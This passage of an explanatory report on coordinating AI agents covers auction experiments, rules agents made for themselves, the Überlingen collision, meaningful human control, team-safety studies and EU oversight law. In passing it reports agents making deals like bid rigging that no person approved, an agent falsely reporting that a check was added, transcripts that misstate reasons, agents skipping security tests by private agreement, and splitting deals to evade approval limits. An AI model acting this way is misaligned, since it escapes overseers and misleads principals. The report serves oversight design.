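| **GLM-5.2** | 21 | 1 | 16 | 6 | 50 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The newer frontier models formed relationships with each other during the auction. In a typical coalition, two agents agreed to take turns at the front for the rest of the task. Some agents gave up a better place to keep an earlier deal, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Agents rarely formed exclusionary coalitions, in which an agent favoured its ally over a rival with a similar request. The older and smaller models relied mostly on ordinary scheduling conventions, and more reasoning did not lead GPT-5.6 Luna to form relationships.

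These relationships depended on memory. GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they remembered earlier rounds and in none when they did not, and trading favours fell from 18% to zero. Agents can't keep promises they have no record of, but the prompts also widened the gap. Agents without memory were instructed not to refer to earlier rounds, while the model that summarised older rounds for the others was instructed to preserve promises and tie-breaking rules. Without that second instruction, agents with memory might form fewer coalitions.

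### Rules that the agents make themselves

When several agents bid the same amount, one agent proposed ranking the tied candidates by ascending task number, because everyone could apply that rule without further discussion. Another agent later cited this as the established rule, even though it ranked that agent third. *SCARCE* reports that agents in a real 2026 incident also devised their own conventions.

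Once the agents have negotiated "lowest task number first", it becomes a fixed rule for every later tie. Agents that meet repeatedly can therefore negotiate once and reuse the result, so the contrast between fixed rules and negotiation is clearest in a single conflict. Reusing the result saves effort, but it has the same weakness as a blind priority order, because the lowest number wins every tie, however urgent the other jobs are.

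The agents seem to turn to such rules when bargaining becomes hard work. From the first task to the third, the share of cases in which they made or cited rules rose from 33% to 73% when they could revise their bids during a negotiation, but fell from 48% to 37% when bids were fixed. *SCARCE* suggests that agents with revisable bids learned that constant renegotiation gained them little.

Agents can also try to renegotiate a rule they made themselves. The Kimi K3 group ranked tied agents by the length of their turns, shortest first, and compared deadlines only if the lengths were equal. In a later round, two agents both bid 1,000. One wanted 120 seconds and had about 225 left before its deadline. The other wanted 150 and had 152 left, so going second would leave it about 32 seconds, too few to be useful. It asked the group to put deadlines first this time. Its rival refused, pointing out that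 the same agent had once won a tie against it under the existing rule. An enforced rule would have prevented this argument, but it would also have stopped the agents from considering whether the rule made sense in this case.

Nothing in *SCARCE* makes agents follow such a convention, and the convention is not self-enforcing, unlike "A before B" in the test-machine game. An agent that ignores a tie-break in its ballot causes no clash and may move up a place. It has a selfish reason to comply only if it expects to benefit in later rounds. If an agent gains 3 now by breaking a deal but loses 1 in every later round, it does better by keeping the deal only if it expects more than three further rounds.

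Many relationships broke down as the runs went on, and bidding wars replaced them. Among GLM-5.3 agents with fixed bids, the median winning bid rose from 350 in the first quarter of the run to 625 in the last. But the experiment may have caused part of this breakdown. After each task, agents received reports with instructions to abandon any strategy that had not led to a finished program, and no model finished one in the first task.

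Agreements between agents can also defeat the purpose of the auction. *SCARCE* compares an agreement to take turns at the front with bid rotation, in which companies secretly agree whose turn it is to win a contract. Two agents that take turns no longer need to outbid each other, so their bids reveal less about which one needs the machine more.

Some shared habits may not be conventions. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) warns that different social processes can produce similar results, so agreement alone does not show that a group has developed a norm. Copies of the same model might all choose the lowest task number independently, just as many agents from different developers chose alphabetical order in the tests by Hayler and colleagues. The agent that cited an established rule against its own interest is better evidence of a norm, but it is only one example.

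Conventions may also change when the group does, while an enforced rule stays the same when new agents arrive. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents developed shared conventions through repeated interaction, and small committed groups then overturned them.

*SCARCE* does not establish whether the agents' institutions improved or worsened the results. It does not compare them with a central scheduler, and the tasks were so hard that finished programs could not be used to measure performance. Another limitation is that language models classified the agents' behaviour, using categories drafted by another model and revised by the researchers. The evidence that newer agents form institutions is fairly good, but it does not yet give designers a reason to encourage or forbid them.

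### Measuring compliance

An experiment could put the same agents through the same conflicts under four conditions, which are an enforced priority order, the same order only stated in a prompt, binding deals, and non-binding promises. Some agents should have tight deadlines that they could miss by waiting. The researchers should count violations from the machine's log, much as *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* checks the merged code instead of trusting the agents' reports. They should also settle the tasks and the analysis in advance, as Nikolaev did when he ruled out adjusting his planner after seeing the results.

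The experiment should count how many promises the agents made, how many they could have kept and how many they kept. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) offers a workable definition of a broken promise. An agent breaks a promise if it publicly commits to something specific and then acts differently without first withdrawing or renegotiating the commitment.

The results would show when enforcement is worthwhile. For example, if a violation spoils a run worth 10 units and enforcement uses 0.1 units per conflict, enforcement gives a net gain once agents would otherwise break the rule in more than 1% of conflicts.

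Testing the agents' own conventions would require longer runs, with tasks the agents can finish and a central scheduler for comparison. The groups should include different models, and new agents should join partway through. If the conventions lasted and the agents finished as much work as under the scheduler, designers could let agents propose rules and have the runtime enforce the ones that work. If the conventions mainly helped established agents keep newcomers away from the machine, designers would have good reason to restrict private messages or stop ballots from deciding the order.

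## When do humans stay in control?

Agents can follow every rule and keep every promise and still do something nobody wanted. Suppose agents A and B both have deadlines tonight and agree to skip the nightly security tests so that both can use the test machine. The runtime carries out the deal and both agents keep to it, but no person knows about it, even though an operator with a stop button may have been watching the whole time.

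In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person's presence in the process is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part but controls very little. The two philosophers wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, where many governments demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. They propose two conditions a system must meet, called tracking and tracing.

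Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter for those reasons, so that it would act differently if either were different. One example of a system that fails to do this is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photos. It got the answers right, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The rule "A before B" can have the same flaw. If A happens to have the more urgent job every night for a month, the rule gives the right result every time, but it would also put A first on a night when B had an emergency.

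Tracing means that at least one person who designed or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in that chain is in control, because no one person meets both conditions. That person doesn't have to act at the moment of decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink beforehand.

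The definition of meaningful human control does not specify whose reasons a system must respond to. They can be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. This matters when agents have different principals, because a deal may closely follow the wishes of agent A's principal and ignore those of agent B's. A system can also meet the definition and still serve bad ends. The definition sets no general threshold for how responsive a system must be.

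### People who decide in advance

Fixed rules make tracing fairly easy because a named person can write, test and approve each rule before any agent uses it. Tracking is harder, as a rule responds only to the facts its designer built into it. If a rule goes wrong while the designer is unavailable, whoever is on duty may not understand what the system is doing.

Aviation has decades of experience with this problem. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works without help from the ground. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry into a mid-air collision near Überlingen, explains how it works at cruising altitude:

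1. The TCAS unit in each aircraft queries the transponders of other aircraft nearby. Every second, it recalculates how long it will be until they are closest.
2. When this time falls to about 48 seconds and the aircraft would pass too close, the unit announces "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre yet.
3. At about 35 seconds, the unit tells the pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".
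4. If the danger persists, a unit can call for a faster climb or descent. Under some conditions, the units can also reverse both instructions.

The collision-avoidance units avoid giving instructions that would make the flight paths cross, so the lower aircraft normally descends. If both units choose the same direction at once, the one with the higher transponder address changes its choice. Every aircraft has a different address, so this rule breaks the kind of tie that leaves identical robots stuck at a doorway. The crews don't have to discuss which way to go, and they would hardly have time to.

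### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane carrying two pilots were approaching the same point over southern Germany. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet, and the distance between them was shrinking by about 365 metres per second.

A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He was also handling a delayed Airbus at a second workstation. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and phoned him eleven times without getting through.

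The BFU reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| **50** | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| **43** | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| **36** | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| **29** | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
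| **22** | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
| **13** | The Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller did not hear them |
| **8** | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |
| **0** | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on this flight pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

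Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so the Tupolev would have passed that far beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, the two would have moved apart.

The controller did not know that TCAS had given any instructions. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS equipment could send its instructions to controllers automatically, but this function was not yet in use, so the Boeing's crew had to report by radio. Their report came 23 seconds after the instruction, delayed partly because the frequency was busy. TCAS could not reverse its instructions either, because the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction and they were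 descending almost in step.

The rules did not make clear whether the pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction. Another left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres, but it also described following controllers' instructions correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

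The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's continued descent as the immediate causes. It also blamed the contradictory regulations and the staffing in Zurich. The BFU believed the only sensible procedure is that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction without delay and then report it to the controller. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots, ICAO now agrees that TCAS takes priority over air traffic control.

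The controller and the pilots were present and able to act, but none of them had the information to act well. Tracing leads further back, to people who could have changed the staffing and the rules long before that night. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, which ran Swiss air traffic control, accepted that its controller training and safety management had not worked properly.

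People may still be right to override a fixed rule in some cases. The BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but points out that in those seconds a pilot has nothing better than TCAS to base it on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a pilot may sometimes overrule a collision-avoidance system, for example when the other pilot is obviously ignoring it. The Boeing's crew could hardly have used that exception, since they could not judge the Tupolev's height in the dark. The two philosophers also argue that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make such checks possible. For the pilots at Überlingen, this would have meant finding out before take-off which instruction took priority.

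The same contradiction could occur on a test machine if an operator told B in a chat message to start its tests while the runtime was giving the machine to A. Both agents would be following a legitimate instruction, but they would spoil each other's runs.

### Reading what agents have agreed

Negotiating agents can respond to facts that no designer foresaw, such as a deadline that moved this afternoon. This helps tracking if each agent represents its principal well. Tracing is harder because an agent's developer doesn't know what deals it will make, and a principal who asked for a bug fix may not know that the agent can bargain at all. The agents in *SCARCE*, for example, promised each other future turns that no person had approved.

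People can read only so many negotiation transcripts. If a test machine has 100 conflicts a day and each negotiation runs to 1,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours a day. Reading the transcripts afterwards also does not stop a bad deal. GameChat's robots usually settled who went through a door first within a few seconds, so a supervisor would barely have had time to read the first message.

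Transcripts do not always give the true reasons for a decision, because a model can justify its choice with an argument that played no part in it. Transcripts can also be wrong about what an agent did. In *CooperBench*, for example, a false report that a check had been added could be discovered only by reading the code.

### When nobody in the team feels responsible

Even agents with the same goal can lose track of who is responsible for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Claude models from Anthropic to compare single agents with teams built from the same model. In the two software tasks, each team had a project manager who divided the work among eight coders. The coders could not message one another.

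In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To catch 95% of them, it had to treat at least 27, which costs an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treats nobody else. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

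Programs built by teams usually caught fewer cases than those built by single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model. It was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on another task.

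Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements and gave it to all the coders. Each change alone helped with only some models. Using both was the most reliable, and on the sepsis task it brought teams back to the level of single agents for every model.

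To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, in percentage points. The second column shows how much of the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours:

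| | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain left after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 24 | 4 |
| **Group chat** | 13 | 3 |
| **Safety lead** | 26 | 6 |
| **Safety document** | 15 | 14 |
| **Lead and document** | 32 | 12 |

The figures combine all five models, and the gain from the group chat could be due to chance. Most of the single agent's advantage seems to come from checking the whole program and repairing it. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job, even when they saw a harmful result. A safety lead restored the checking. The document hardly affected checking, and probably worked by making each coder more cautious. On the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

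In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also raised Opus 4.1's teams above the level of a single agent, and adding a safety document raised them further.

These experiments suggest that more conversation is a poor substitute for clearly assigned responsibility, though they didn't compare fixed rules with negotiation, and the agents had no rival owners. An agent serving as safety lead doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a person. But it would let an operator question one agent and approve one document instead of reading nine transcripts. In the experiments an agent wrote the document, and it would be easy to add a step where a person approves it.

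### Designs that keep a person in charge

The designs that follow rest mostly on argument, though some of their parts have support from the experiments with runtimes and coding agents.

Human pre-emption means a person can interrupt a conflict and decide it. After Überlingen, the obvious precaution is to send the person's decision through the runtime rather than to one of the agents. The runtime can then take the machine from A, refuse any late commands from A and give B its turn. The runtime should also show its decisions to the operator automatically, since a report from a busy agent may arrive too late. The designer has to decide what counts as a safe stop. An agent can usually abandon a test run at any moment, but stopping it halfway through a database change may do more harm than letting it finish.

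Escalation thresholds determine which deals a person must approve. If agents make 100 deals a day and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all would take five hours. An operator with one hour a day can check 20, so the threshold should escalate about that many, perhaps the most expensive ones and all irreversible ones. The system also needs a default in case nobody answers. It could let reversible deals go ahead after ten minutes and hold irreversible ones until someone approves them.

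An agent can easily get around an approval threshold that applies only to single deals. If deals above 100 credits need approval, the agent can make ten deals of 99 credits each and spend 990 without approval. A spending limit should therefore also cover the daily total across all agents of one principal, because an agent might start copies of itself.

Deals should expire, because the facts behind them change. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) discusses this problem in telephone networks, where several AI controllers manage the same equipment. One may use more resources to speed up traffic while another cuts them to save energy, and each decision looks reasonable alone. The paper proposes that the system record the assumptions behind each decision and recheck the decision when one of them changes. If B gets the first turn because of a nine o'clock deadline,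 the deal would lapse when the deadline moves to next week. The proposal still needs experimental testing. A fixed expiry time is cruder, but it also covers changes that nobody thought to list.

Belter and Głąbowski also point to an older design called Simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when the first behaves unsafely. On the test machine, the agents could negotiate until they broke a spending limit or ran out of turns, and the runtime would then apply "A before B".

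Logs should record what the agents did as well as what they said. For each turn on the machine, the runtime could store the commands, the deal or rule behind them, the version of the rule and the name of anyone who approved it. An investigator could then compare an agent's account with its actions, as the BFU compared what the crews said with the flight data.

A named person should control changes to the rule. Agents may have good suggestions, since they see cases the designer did not, but one agent in *SCARCE* asked to change a tie-break just when it was about to lose by it. A sensible procedure would let agents propose changes, have a person test and approve them, and apply them only to later conflicts.

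### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
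- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

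These duties do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The original general date was 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.

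Article 14 favours neither fixed rules nor negotiation. It would usually cover agents that rank job applicants, but not two coding agents that share a test machine. Its list of requirements fits the tracing condition quite well, since it calls for overseers who understand the system and can intervene. But a stop button on each system may not be enough when several interact. If an operator stops agent A while it holds a lock, agent B may wait forever unless the runtime also releases the lock.

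### Choosing an approach

Five features of a conflict affect which approach suits it: how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the actions, what is at stake, how many owners the agents have and how familiar the conflict is. The table separates conclusions with some evidence from those based on argument alone.

| Situation | Approach it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Seconds to decide** | fixed rule | Evidenced: at Überlingen, a second source of instructions defeated a rule that needed only seconds |
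| **Minutes or hours to decide** | negotiation with a limit on turns | Partly evidenced: several rounds of talk before acting nearly eliminated one model's deadlocks in *DPBench* |
| **Actions that nobody can undo** | fixed rule that holds them back | Evidenced by the email tests of *Atomix*. The case for human approval is argued |
| **Actions that are easy to undo** | negotiation or agents' own judgement, within a fixed rule | Partly evidenced: CoAgent's agents repaired most conflicts, but they did not bargain |
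| **Similar needs and low stakes** | fixed rule | Argued, from the arithmetic of the 10-or-4 example |
| **Very unequal needs** | negotiation, or a rule that takes reports | Argued from the same arithmetic, and only if agents are honest or have no reason to lie |
| **Serious harm possible** | fixed limits, with escalation to a person | Argued |
| **One owner** | fixed rule | Argued: the owner can impose whatever rule is best overall |
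| **Several owners** | negotiation under a rule they all accept | Argued. The value of enforcement is evidenced: binding deals raised scores in the tests by Wyse and colleagues |
| **Familiar conflicts** | fixed rule | Evidenced by the tests of explicit conditions by Lyu, Ren and colleagues |
| **New kinds of conflict** | negotiation with a fixed default | Argued. The weakness of rules is evidenced by the dangers that explicit conditions missed in the tests by Zheng and colleagues |

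These features can favour different methods. Aircraft have many owners, which favours negotiation, but their crews have only seconds to prevent an irreversible accident. Governments and airlines can spend years negotiating a rule, which crews then follow without discussion. Companies whose agents share a machine could similarly agree on an emergency rule in advance and leave ordinary turns to negotiation. When the features conflict, lack of time and irreversibility should probably count most, because people can correct an unfair allocation the next day.
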